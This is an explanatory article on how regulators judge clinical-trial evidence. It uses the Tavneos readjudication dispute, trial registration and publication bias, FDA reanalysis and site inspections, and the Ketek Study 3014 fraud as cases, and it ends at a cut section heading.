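Amgen reports Duke's p-value as 0.0282, but that figure is one-sided and the threshold is 0.025, so avacopan narrowly failed to show superiority. Adjusted for differences between patients, its estimated advantage over prednisone was 9.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.3 to 19.9. At week 26, 68.1 per cent of avacopan patients and 67.1 per cent of prednisone patients were in remission.

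Duke agreed with four of the five week 52 changes that Jayne had made, which supports Amgen's claim that most of the corrections were reasonable. But the selection still mattered, because the drug missed the limit once doctors had reviewed everyone by the same method.

Amgen argues that a near miss should not disqualify a drug. The company designed the trial to detect an 18-point difference, so it had too few patients to confirm one of 10 points. The FDA has approved drugs after similar misses, as it did in 2017 with the blood-clot drug betrixaban, which had a p-value of 0.054. Robert Gibbons, a University of Chicago statistician who gave Amgen a declaration, adds that 0.028 is not meaningfully different from 0.025. He has a point about the strength of the evidence, but setting a limit in advance serves little purpose if regulators waive it whenever a result comes close.

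Amgen also says that avacopan doesn't need to beat prednisone. Duke's results met the trial's standard for non-inferiority, which was to rule out avacopan being more than 20 points worse. They ruled out a deficit of more than 7.5 points at week 26 and 0.3 points at week 52. The median patient on avacopan took over 80 per cent less steroid than the median patient on prednisone. If the two treatments control the disease equally well, the lower steroid dose is a real benefit. But matching prednisone proves little unless prednisone added much to the effect of the background drugs that everyone took.

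The FDA says it told ChemoCentryx in 2016 that it would not consider approving avacopan unless the drug proved superior at week 52. Amgen reads the meeting minutes as covering only what would show that avacopan could replace steroids, a claim that is not on the label. It also points out that the officials who approved the drug cited the lower relapse rate and the shortage of treatments for a rare, dangerous disease.

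The last part of the defence is evidence from ordinary medical practice. More than 8,000 Americans have taken Tavneos, and Amgen cites seven studies comparing it with other treatment, along with more than 20 studies of groups of patients. In one large study of insurance claims, patients on Tavneos relapsed at 0.81 times the rate of those on standard treatment alone, but the confidence interval (0.59 to 1.13) is compatible with no difference. A pooled analysis of 71 studies found Tavneos about as effective as standard treatment. These studies provide some reassurance that the drug is not much worse than the alternatives, but because doctors chose who received it, they can't replace a sound randomised trial.

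Amgen says that none of the statements the FDA identified as false was untrue and that no regulation required ChemoCentryx to report the first analysis. It says the records of the readjudication were in the trial's master file, where inspectors could have read them. It also complains that the FDA published patient numbers and treatment assignments while Duke was still working. Duke had its doctors attest that they had not seen this information.

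### The FDA's answer

The FDA rejected a new readjudication before Duke finished it. In its view, only the analysis from 5 November 2019 counts, because Medpace had checked the data and followed the plan, and nobody yet knew the result. Each further analysis gives an ineffective drug another chance to pass. Different doctors may also judge the same records differently, and anyone organising a new review now knows what result the company needs.

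Gibbons disputes the statistical argument, saying that Duke tested the same hypothesis by the same method and so did not create the usual problem of repeated testing. Although a full, blinded review is much safer than a search for favourable cases, some useless drugs would pass at the second reading if regulators accepted such reviews only from companies whose first result had failed. The dispute matters less than it might have because avacopan missed the limit on Duke's reading too.

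The FDA also argues that if a company could hide a failed analysis, sell the drug for years and then ask for a new review once someone found out, it would have little reason to report the failure. The agency therefore wants to withdraw approval on two grounds, a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works and untrue statements in the marketing application. It does not need to show that Jayne's five decisions were wrong, and it takes no position on whether they were. Amgen objects that the agency raised the second ground only after the company refused in January to withdraw the drug voluntarily.

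Safety concerns make the missing proof of benefit more serious, although they are not a formal ground for withdrawal. The FDA has counted 76 cases of liver injury possibly or probably linked to avacopan, including eight deaths. Seven of the 76 patients had vanishing bile duct syndrome, in which the small ducts inside the liver disappear.

### Where the drug stands

The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, retracted the paper on 29 June 2026 over concerns about the data. The European Medicines Agency had recommended revoking the drug's approval that month (Reuters, in Medical Dialogues, *Amgen Seeks FDA Hearing, Files New Data to Prevent Tavneos Market Withdrawal*), and the EU revoked the approval in August. European regulators reportedly found "serious breaches" of the trial's protocol (Kansteiner, 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*).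 The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced on 1 September that it had concluded its own reassessment of the drug's benefits and risks.

Health Canada asked for more evidence on avacopan before deciding, and found it insufficient. In *TAVNEOS (avacopan)*, it tells doctors not to start new patients on the drug and gives existing patients until 22 May 2027 to change treatment.

Tavneos was still on sale in the United States at the start of December 2026. Amgen has asked the FDA to drop the case, rule in its favour or hold a hearing before a public advisory committee. The FDA says the drug can stay on the market until Amgen withdraws it or the commissioner orders its removal. No such order has been announced. About 3,500 Americans were taking the drug in February.

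A new randomised trial could provide better evidence than another analysis of the old one. When the FDA approved Tavneos in 2021, it required such a trial, mainly to study safety, and ChemoCentryx agreed that the trial would also measure effectiveness. As of the company's last annual report before the April letter, the trial had enrolled 21 of the planned 300 patients.

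## Registering trials and reporting every result

A plan fixed in advance protects outsiders only if they know the trial exists. Registration puts the trial and its planned outcomes on the public record before the trial starts. Results reporting means posting a summary of the findings in a public database, whether or not a journal publishes them.

Without duties to register trials and report their results, a company could run a trial, dislike the result and never mention it. Doctors would then read mainly about successes, which researchers call publication bias. A company could also publish a trial but lead with an outcome that turned out well instead of the one it had planned. Readers can detect this outcome switching by comparing the article with the registry entry. Registration does not help much if the company never posts the results, because people can tell that the trial took place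 but not what it found.

### Who needs a public registry

The FDA needs a trial registry less than most regulators and researchers do, because companies seeking approval must send it their failed trials too. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, point out that the agency also receives the protocols before the trials start, so a company can't easily change an endpoint unnoticed. Researchers who pool published trials don't have this protection, and regulators elsewhere may know only what the company chooses to file with them. The FDA does publish its reviews of the drugs it approves, but they can run to hundreds of pages, and few doctors read them.

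Veronica Irvin, who co-wrote the reviews of the 2017 and 2022 approvals, told Oregon State University, her employer, that for many drugs companies need to share the results of only two trials. That seems wrong for the marketing application, which must include failed trials too, and even by the university's own account the FDA may see the full results. Her description is closer to the truth for results made public. For the drugs approved in 2017, companies had completed an average of 5.82 studies per drug before approval but had disclosed the results of only 1.42 on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry.

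### How hidden trials change the odds

With a 2.5 per cent chance of a false success in each trial, a useless drug succeeds in two out of two only 0.06 per cent of the time. If the company runs ten trials and reports only the best two, the chance that both are successes is about 2.5 per cent, roughly 40 times the chance with two trials. Among 10,000 useless drugs, about 250 would have two successful trials reported, instead of 6.

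A doctor who reads the two successful trials can't tell which of these situations produced them, because the articles would look the same, including the p-values. The doctor needs to know how many trials the company ran, and a complete registry provides that number. It matters even more when a single success is enough, since a company that ran five trials of a useless drug would have a 12 per cent chance of at least one success.

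Turner and colleagues found seven trials of the antidepressant vilazodone, which the FDA approved in 2011, in the agency's files. Two were positive and five were negative. Journals published only the two positive trials, so a doctor searching the literature would have found no negative ones. The drug's effect size was 0.28 in the published trials, compared with 0.16 in the FDA's data. Effect size is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the normal spread of patients' scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. When the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the difference between the published and FDA results almost disappeared. But the FDA approves doses partly because they did well in trials, so the narrower comparison leaves out some of the failures.

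Even when a regulator knows about every trial, it must still decide how many failures are too many. epocrates' *When two positive trials outweigh a dozen negatives* (2026) recounts that the FDA approved another antidepressant, gepirone, in 2023 although it knew that most of the trials had failed. The People's Pharmacy's *FDA Drug Approval Standards* counts two successes and 11 failures. An ineffective drug would succeed in at least two of 13 trials about 4 per cent of the time. A drug that succeeds in half its trials, which is typical of approved antidepressants, would succeed in two or fewer of 13 about 1 per cent of the time. Gepirone's record would be unusual in either case, so a weak drug seems the most likely explanation. This calculation is rough because it treats all 13 trials as equally informative.

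### The rules since 1997

Congress ordered a US trial registry in 1997, mainly to help seriously ill people find trials to join. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but many companies ignored it. The maker of the antidepressant paroxetine had left some trials in young people unpublished and presented another, Study 329, as a success. After this caused a scandal, the editors of leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would refuse to publish unregistered trials. When the policy took effect in 2005, registrations rose by 73 per cent in five months. In 2007, Congress made registration compulsory for many more trials and added a requirement to post results.

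| Rule | Who must act | What they must post, and when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act, 1997 | Sponsors testing drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases | A description of the trial, soon after it opens | None specific to registration |
| Medical journals' policy, 2005 | Anyone who wants to publish a trial in a participating journal | The trial's design and primary outcome, before the first patient enrols | The journal rejects the article |
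| Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, 2007 | The sponsor, or a lead researcher it names, for most drug and device trials after phase I with a link to the US | Registration within 21 days of the first enrolment; results within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome | Up to $10,000, then up to $10,000 a day if the breach continues more than 30 days after notice; possible loss of federal grants |
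| Final rule, in force from January 2017 | The same | Results for products the FDA has not approved as well; the protocol and statistical analysis plan along with the results | The same, adjusted for inflation |

The one-year deadline has a large exception. A company still seeking its first approval for a drug can certify this and delay the results for up to two more years, usually until 30 days after the FDA's decision. A drug can therefore legally go on sale before the public sees the results of the trials behind it.

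Government agencies originally read the 2007 act as requiring results only for products already approved when the trial ended. In 2020 a federal judge rejected that reading, so sponsors must also report results from older trials of products that the FDA approved later.

### Antidepressants at the FDA and in print

Publication bias is hard to measure from journals alone because they don't show which trials went unpublished. In 2008 Turner and colleagues therefore started with the FDA's files. They listed 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and then searched the journals for each trial. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Companies left 22 of the other 36 unpublished. Another 11 appeared in articles that presented them as successes, and only three were reported as failures.

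A doctor who read every published trial would have found 94 per cent positive, while the FDA's figure was 51 per cent. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The drugs still did better than placebo, but by about a quarter less than the articles suggested. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (Ioannidis, 2008) raised the harsher possibility that the drugs' effectiveness was "an evidence myth".

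For the 2022 update, Turner's team repeated the exercise with four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The agency judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals published all 15 as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven appeared as negative, six never appeared, and two appeared only in a joint article that presented them as a success. That article used a different method for handling patients who dropped out, and its pooled result was significant. Pooling the FDA's figures for the same two trials gives a p-value of 0.27.

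| | Older drugs (1987–2002) | Newer drugs (2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in FDA files | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials that journals reported as negative | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Effect size in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The update counts the older trials slightly differently, with four of 37 negative trials reported honestly. By either count, reporting improved, although the sample is small and all eight badly reported newer trials came from two drugs. The researchers think the registration rules played a major part but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the change anyway.

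In their list of newer trials, all 22 with a registry number reached a journal in some form, while only two of the eight without one did. Public registration may have made the registered trials harder to leave unpublished. But the unregistered trials were mostly older, and five were failed trials of vilazodone, so other differences could explain the pattern.

### Heart trials before and after registration

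Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared results before and after registration became normal. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

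The success rate may have fallen because researchers could no longer pick their best outcome after seeing the data. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers could have called that measure the primary outcome, the success rate would have been close to the earlier one. Kaplan and Irvin also checked other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, and most of the later trials had industry support, which should have made positive results more likely.

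Other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute became more involved in designing trials. Since every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effect of time. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop.

Their list of trials gives two more reasons for caution. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had started before 2000, when the registry opened, so their researchers registered them partway through. Registration could still have restrained how they reported the results, but it could not have affected the original design. The later trials also tended to measure different outcomes. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as weight, blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to improve than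 rates of death or heart attack. Only four of the 25 later trials had a primary outcome of that sort.

Large trials often fail in any case. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials from many areas of medicine, and the primary outcome significantly favoured the treatment in only 33 of them. Two successes in 25 is an even lower rate. Registration probably accounts for part of the drop, but the heart trials cannot show how much.

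### Outcomes that change between registry and journal

Registration prevents outcome switching only if someone compares the published article with the registry entry. In late 2015 the COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. The team compared each article with the pre-trial protocol or, if it couldn't get one, with the registry entry. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that the team thought needed a correction.

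On average, the articles properly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. The typical article also added about five new outcomes without declaring them as new. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and 23 of the letters were published. Some editors disputed the method, partly because registry entries can be vague or out of date. The count also includes missing secondary outcomes, which are much less serious than a replaced primary outcome, and it does not mean that 58 trials reached the wrong conclusion. But all five journals had endorsed reporting standards that forbid undeclared changes, and their editors and reviewers had missed such changes or let them through.

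### Late results and uncollected fines

Many sponsors miss the legal deadline for results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials whose results were due under the final rule. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41 per cent of them, and on time or late for 64 per cent. The odds of meeting the deadline were about three times as high for companies as for universities and hospitals.

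The FDA has done little to enforce the reporting law. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance to Acceleron Pharma, over a cancer drug trial, in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. By the end of 2024 it had sent only a handful of these notices and had not fined anyone. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the agency had failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines. That figure assumes the maximum fine for every overdue day, but daily fines begin only after the FDA has sent a notice and the sponsor has had 30 days to respond, so the government could not have just billed sponsors for that amount. Still, the FDA could have sent many more notices, which take little effort and often prompt the sponsor to post its results.

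Figures for new drugs can make compliance look worse than it is. Of the 413 registered studies of the drugs approved in 2022, only 103 had posted results, and Labiotech's *Does the FDA need to tighten its grip on drug trials* reports that sponsors posted 6 per cent of study results within six months of approval. Such counts can include phase I trials and trials still running, for which no results are due. The exception for drugs awaiting approval also explains some of the delay. For 33 of the 46 drugs approved in 2017, at least one new result appeared within nine months after approval, often from a study that had finished before the FDA began its review. Those companies may have followed the law, but the first doctors to prescribe the drugs could not read those results.

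### The dispute over Auvelity

The antidepressant Auvelity combines bupropion, an older antidepressant, with the cough suppressant dextromethorphan. In 2018 its maker, Axsome Therapeutics, compared it with bupropion alone in a six-week trial called ASCEND. *Effect of AXS-05 (Dextromethorphan-Bupropion) in Major Depressive Disorder* (2022), in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, reports that patients on the combination improved by an average of 13.7 points on a 60-point depression scale, against 8.8 points on bupropion (p < 0.001). Axsome's chief executive told *Psychiatric Times* that ASCEND was one of the pivotal trials behind the marketing application.

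In November 2026 the physician Kevin Kennedy disputed that account in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*, a letter published in the same journal. He writes that he spent more than 200 hours reading FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings, and that the agency's analysis differs greatly from the article. If he is right, ASCEND belongs with the 11 older antidepressant trials that journals presented as successes although the FDA did not consider them positive.

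The agency's files provide some indirect support. FDA's *Other Review(s)* (2022) includes an August 2021 memo that mentions "outstanding clinical deficiencies" and a plan to refuse approval, but does not name ASCEND or describe the deficiencies. The FDA extended its review instead and approved the drug in August 2022. Approval doesn't show that the agency accepted ASCEND, because Axsome also had a larger trial, GEMINI, in which the drug beat a placebo.

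The registry entry shows no obvious switch of primary outcome. A copy of the entry on Syfrah, last updated in September 2021, gives the average change over the six weeks as the primary outcome, as the article does, and lists the change at week 6 separately. Both measures favoured the drug in the article, so a switch between them would not explain a negative verdict. The results passed the registry's quality check in July 2021, about two and a half years after the trial ended. Axsome may have been entitled to that delay because it was seeking a first approval.

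A likelier source of disagreement is which patients were analysed. Axsome randomised 97 people but analysed only 80, because an independent assessor did not confirm that the other 17 had sufficiently severe depression, or depression at all. This excluded five of the 48 patients on the combination and 12 of the 49 on bupropion. Chance would produce an imbalance this large about one time in 15. The assessor did not know who was taking which drug and saw only records from before treatment, and according to the article, the company had planned the exclusions in advance. Even so, an analysis of all 97 patients might give a different result.

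The article's margins of error are also odd. The margin is about 1.9 points for the six-week average and 4.1 points for week 6 alone. Averaging five visits would reduce the margin this much only if one patient's five scores were as unrelated as scores from five different people. But a patient who is very depressed one week is usually still depressed the next, so the published p-value is probably too small. This can't fully explain a negative verdict, though, because the 4.9-point gap between the groups would still be significant with the wider margin.

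Few people outside the company could have checked the plan while the trial was running. Axsome gave the trial sites a version of the protocol that described ASCEND as a safety study with exploratory measures of benefit, and put the details of the main analysis in a statistical analysis plan that the sites did not receive. It did this to keep doctors' expectations from influencing how they scored patients, which is a reasonable aim in a depression trial. But it also left those doctors unable to notice if the analysis changed.

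The disagreement matters because GEMINI can't show whether dextromethorphan adds anything to bupropion. Bupropion is an effective antidepressant available as a cheap generic, and a combination containing it could beat a placebo even if dextromethorphan did nothing. ASCEND was designed to test whether dextromethorphan contributes. Axsome's larger trial comparing the combination with bupropion, in patients whose depression had not responded to other drugs, missed its primary endpoint in 2020.

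Other authors have repeated the journal's version. The review *New and emerging pharmacologic treatments for MDD* describes ASCEND as a trial of 80 participants and gives the published remission rates, 46.5 per cent on the combination and 16.2 per cent on bupropion, but doesn't mention the 17 excluded patients. Axsome has also stated that it randomised 80 patients, although its own article reports 97.

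## How regulators recheck the data and inspect trial sites

Sponsors send the FDA the record of every patient, so it can check whether the 17 patients whom Axsome left out of its analysis would have changed the result, which a registry entry can't show. FDA staff can also visit the hospitals and clinics that produced the records.

Reanalysis means running the statistics again on the participant-level data of a finished trial, using the sponsor's method or a different one. For the invented painkiller, reviewers would start from the pain scores of the 200 patients in the marketing application. Replication would require a new trial with new patients. In a readjudication, as in the Tavneos dispute, doctors would judge the same 200 patients again. An audit would compare the submitted scores with the notes that nurses made at the time. Reanalysis is quick and cheap, but it relies on the submitted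 scores, so it can't prove that they are genuine or that the drug would work in other patients.

### Inside an FDA review

Sponsors send the FDA two sets of data files for each main trial, in a standard layout that saves reviewers from learning a new format for every company. One set holds the data almost as the sites recorded them, such as each pain score at each visit. The other holds what the sponsor worked out from those data, such as whether a patient counts as a success. A reviewer who rebuilds the second set from the first might discover that the sponsor counted a patient as a success when their pain fell by 48 per cent, although the protocol required 50.

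The agency's statisticians then rerun the primary analysis and usually get the sponsor's result. They learn more by comparing the analysis with the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, to see whether the sponsor changed the endpoint or left out patients it had said it would include.

Next, reviewers test the sponsor's assumptions about missing data. Suppose eight of the painkiller's 50 successes were patients who quit the trial early, and the sponsor classified them by their last recorded pain scores. If reviewers count all eight as failures, the drug leads by only 42 to 35 and the p-value rises from 0.016 to about 0.15. Reviewers can also calculate how many of the eight would have to be failures for the drug to miss the limit, which statisticians call a tipping-point analysis. Here two would be enough, so the result depends on patients whose pain nobody measured at week 12.

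Physicians on the review team read individual case report forms. US rules require sponsors to submit the form for every patient who died or who left the trial because of an adverse event. The form may show that a patient listed in the sponsor's table as leaving because of "fatigue" also had yellow skin and abnormal blood tests, which point to liver damage.

When reviewers find something in the data that doesn't fit, they write to the sponsor, sometimes in several rounds. This works only if the sponsor answers candidly, and ChemoCentryx did not when the agency asked about the Tavneos database.

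For a contested drug, the FDA may also convene an advisory committee, which hears both the sponsor's analysis and the agency's. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who studies drug regulation, said the agency had held such meetings for 5 to 10 per cent of new drug approvals and was cutting back (Craven, 2025, *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data*).

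### How reanalysis narrowed a cancer drug's label

Olaparib blocks an enzyme that cells use to repair their DNA. It works best against tumours with a faulty BRCA gene, which already repair DNA poorly. Its makers tested it together with a standard hormone drug in a trial of 796 men with advanced prostate cancer, whether or not they had the BRCA fault. Across the whole trial, olaparib significantly delayed the cancer's progression, and the companies asked the FDA to approve it for all such patients.

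FDA reviewers split the patients by BRCA status. In the 85 men with a known fault, the hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.24, meaning these events occurred at about a quarter of the rate on olaparib as on placebo. For death alone it was 0.30. In the other 711 men, the ratio was 0.77 for progression or death and 0.92 for death alone, and the confidence interval for death (0.74 to 1.14) was compatible with no benefit or some harm. Much of the overall benefit had therefore come from a small group of patients. The agency's advisers voted 11 to 1, with one abstention, to restrict the drug to men with the BRCA fault, and the FDA did so in May 2023.

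Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, whose article Craven describes, call this finding "indiscernible in the published report". The FDA's split was exploratory, a weakness reviewers would point out if a sponsor had done the same. But there was a good biological reason to expect the difference, and olaparib has side effects such as anaemia that are hard to justify without a clear gain in survival. European regulators had approved the combination five months earlier without requiring patients to have a BRCA fault. The two agencies may have weighed the same risks differently.

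The same article describes the FDA's review of sotorasib, a lung cancer drug from Amgen. Doctors in the trial knew who was taking which drug, and their readings of the scans favoured sotorasib. The company had also asked for new readings of some scans, which changed the interim results. Journals had reported that more patients dropped out of one group early on, but they had not reported these other problems. The FDA let the drug stay on the market under its existing conditional approval but refused to make that approval permanent.

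Craven also spoke to Joseph Ross, a Yale professor, who suggested that the US National Library of Medicine index the FDA's reviews so that doctors searching for a drug would find them next to journal articles. This would cost much less than having the agency write its own articles.

### Europe's trial of raw data

The European Medicines Agency has relied mainly on companies' reports of their trials. Companies send it summaries or lists of individual patients' data in PDF files, as it explains in *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. A reviewer can look up a patient in a PDF but can't easily load thousands of patients' records into a statistics program. The agency already has the power to ask for the data in a usable form.

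In 2022 the European Medicines Agency started a pilot in which companies could volunteer to submit such data. It planned to include about ten applications over two to three years. The interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, gives a count of five by December 2023, and the agency's *Clinical study data pilot* gives nine by November 2024. The aims were to check benefits and harms, study how the body handles a drug, and choose trial sites for inspection.

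In a survey of the participants, 83 per cent said that having the data improved the assessment in at least one way, such as by letting reviewers answer some of their own questions instead of sending them to the company. Of those asked about site inspections, 93 per cent thought the data could help inspectors pick sites sooner or use their time better. The participants thought detailed reanalysis was most useful for complicated applications and for drugs whose benefits might not outweigh their risks. They also reported that European agencies needed more people who could program and run the analyses.

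The survey is weak evidence that raw data lead to better decisions. Everyone involved had volunteered, and a company with something to hide would be unlikely to volunteer. The European Medicines Agency reports no case in which the data changed an approval or a label. It recommended continuing the pilot, with simple summaries of the data for every application and deeper analysis for selected ones. It has since extended the pilot until further notice. The European Commission has separately proposed requiring companies to submit the data with every application for a new medicine.

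### What inspectors look for

Reanalysis relies on the data in the file, so inspectors must check that those data match what happened to patients. FDA reviewers choose which trial sites to inspect, and inspectors from a different part of the agency visit them. Most visits are routine checks on the data behind a marketing application, usually two to three years after the trial ends. Others follow a complaint, earlier problems or an unusually high number of patients at one site.

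Over several days, inspectors check that patients consented, that an ethics board approved the research and that staff followed the protocol. They may also compare the doctor's notes in the hospital record with the data the sponsor received. If a patient's form in a painkiller trial shows a large improvement but the doctor's notes from that day record an emergency dose of morphine, the inspectors will want an explanation.

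Inspectors usually give the doctor a written list of problems within a day of finishing. The agency then assigns the inspection one of three classifications. "No action indicated" means few or no violations, and "voluntary action indicated" means violations that the site need not formally answer. "Official action indicated" means violations serious enough to justify a warning letter or a penalty. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015) reports that reviewers typically exclude a site's data after an inspection classified as "official action indicated".

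The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services audits the FDA, which is part of the department. The office's 2007 report, *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials*, found that the FDA's drug centre often disagreed with the agency's inspectors. Between 2000 and 2005, inspectors recommended the most serious of three classifications 195 times, and the centre changed 133 of these, mostly to the middle one. Across the FDA, common reasons for such changes were that officials and lawyers thought the violations too minor for a warning letter, or that the site had promised to improve. The centre also found violations in about a quarter of the inspections that inspectors had considered clean.

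The agency usually responded to the worst findings with a warning letter. CenterWatch reported that over those six years it found serious problems 348 times but disqualified only 26 investigators and formally disqualified data only twice. The last figure makes the agency look more lenient than it was, because a reviewer can leave a site out of the analysis without formally disqualifying its data.

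### How many sites inspectors reach

The inspector general estimated that the FDA inspected 1 per cent of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. The FDA made 2,856 inspections that involved a site visit, and Fox News' *Clinical Trial Inspections Overlooked, Study Finds* gives the total number of sites as roughly 350,000. The inspector general's staff extrapolated that total from a sample of 107 trials in the public registry, because the FDA had no list of trials or sites.

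Newer figures suggest that coverage stayed low. The inspector general's 2010 report on foreign trials found that, for the applications it examined, the FDA had inspected 1.9 per cent of American sites and 0.7 per cent of foreign ones. Foreign sites can strongly affect a trial's result. Large trials often went to Central and South America, where sites averaged about 130 participants, compared with fewer than 40 in Western Europe (Psychiatric News' *Investigation Finds Little Oversight of Foreign Clinical Trial Sites*). Seife reports that the FDA inspected trial sites 644 times in the 2013 fiscal year and put about 2 per cent of those inspections in the worst class.

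Inspectors see more of the evidence than the 1 per cent figure suggests. Many of the sites counted were in early trials or in trials of drugs that were never submitted for approval, and the FDA tends to visit the sites with the most patients. Still, an inspector who visits five of a trial's 100 sites will probably miss an average-sized site where the doctor invented some patients.

### Findings that never reached the journals

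Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, wanted to know what readers of medical journals learn about failed inspections. He searched FDA documents from 1998 to 2013 and found 421 inspections in the worst class. Because the agency had blacked out so much of the text, he could identify only 101 of the roughly 600 trials mentioned. He was able to link 57 published trials to a specific violation.

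The FDA had cited researchers for false information in 22 of the 57 trials, and for problems reporting adverse events in 14. The trials led to 78 journal articles, of which only three mentioned the violations. For 59 of the articles, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication, which left time to report the violations. Seife found no later corrections or retractions that dealt with the problems.

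One article on a stem cell treatment for blocked leg arteries reported that all 26 patients noticed major improvement in the treated leg. According to an FDA document, one of them had a foot amputated two weeks after receiving the cells. In a chemotherapy trial, a researcher falsified blood tests to hide a patient's failing kidneys and liver, and the first dose killed the patient. The researcher went to prison, but none of the articles about that trial mentioned the fraud or the death.

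These 57 trials can't show how common misconduct is, because Seife looked only for trials that had failed an inspection. One bad site can change the result of a large trial, though it need not. A trial of the blood thinner apixaban, with more than 18,000 patients, found fewer deaths among patients taking it than among those taking an older drug, with a p-value of 0.047. Staff at one site in China had apparently altered patient records, and without that site's patients the difference was no longer significant. In RECORD 4, a trial of the rival drug rivaroxaban, inspectors gave eight of the 16 sites they visited the worst rating. They found discarded medical records and signs of improper randomisation, and the FDA judged the whole trial unreliable. The journal article on RECORD 4 doesn't mention the inspectors' findings or the FDA's judgment.

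### Ketek and Study 3014

An FDA inspection found problems in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek (telithromycin), but the agency didn't pass on what it found. In 2001 the FDA's advisers worried about the drug's effects on the liver and heart and asked for a large safety trial. The drug's maker, Aventis, ran Study 3014 with about 24,000 patients and more than 1,800 doctors, and hired PPD, a contract research organisation, to monitor the sites.

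Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled 407 patients, more than any other doctor in the trial, and none of them dropped out. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud* (2007) reports that another site in Gadsden enrolled 12. Aventis paid Kirkman-Campbell $400 per patient, or about $163,000 in all.

In February 2002 PPD sent Ann Marie Cisneros to examine Kirkman-Campbell's site. Cisneros found problems in every consent form she checked and thought one signature was forged. *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008), the record of a hearing by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, describes other warning signs. Kirkman-Campbell reported that her first 300 patients had no adverse events and took the medicine exactly as directed. She had enrolled patients while her office was closed, at times one every 50 to 70 seconds. Some laboratory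 results suggested that she had divided one person's blood among several supposed patients.

Cisneros reported the problems to the trial's ethics board, and PPD reported them to Aventis. Aventis gave some of the data to a mathematician, who had no training in fraud and didn't find any. It decided that Kirkman-Campbell was sloppy, had her sign notes explaining the errors, and submitted her data to the FDA with the rest that July. Aventis would have withheld the data only if it had proof of fraud. Douglas Loveland, an FDA criminal investigator, told the committee that this reasoning was wrong because sloppy data are unreliable too.

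An FDA inspection later that year exposed the fraud. If the agency had picked ten of the 1,800 sites at random, it would have had about a 0.5 per cent chance of visiting this one, so it made sense to inspect the doctor with the most patients. She pleaded guilty in October 2003, and a judge sentenced her to 57 months in prison. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that inspectors recommended criminal investigations of four of the ten sites they visited.

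Her patients made up less than 2 per cent of the trial and could easily have been left out, but the other inspections revealed a much larger problem. In March 2004, a week before the FDA approved Ketek, the agency's inspection division wrote in a memo that the trial involved "multiple instances of fraud" and that the division could not vouch for the data from any site. *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study* (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, 2006) quotes the memo.

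In January 2003, FDA staff showed the results to the advisers who had requested the trial but didn't tell them about the investigation, and the advisers voted for approval. Agency officials later said they had not wanted to compromise a criminal case, according to the Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence*. Some advisers replied that staff could have told them in confidence.

The officials also said that they had searched Study 3014 only for signs of harm and had not relied on it to approve the drug. This was defensible, since a doctor who invents healthy patients would make a drug look safer. But it left the FDA without the large safety trial that its advisers had thought necessary, so the agency turned to reports of adverse events from countries where Ketek was already on sale. David Graham, the FDA epidemiologist who had studied Vioxx, argued that those reports could not have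 revealed the liver problem, so finding no signal in them proved little (The Pump Handle, 2006).

In January 2006, an FDA web page for the public still cited Study 3014 as evidence on Ketek's safety. Commissioner Andrew von Eschenbach later told Congress that the page was wrong, as FDAnews' *Von Eschenbach Defends Agency Decisions Before House Subcommittee* recounts. By then doctors had reported serious liver injuries, including a death. The FDA eventually withdrew its approval for two of Ketek's three uses.

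Aventis said it learned of the fraud only after submitting the data, and that the FDA's investigators had tools that a sponsor might not have. Loveland thought the company should have known but could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that it did. The FDA's best defence of the approval was that it had not relied on the study. Prosecutors declined to charge Aventis, writing that this fact and the FDA's approval of the drug while its investigation was under way made a conviction highly unlikely.

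### Data that change before the regulator sees them

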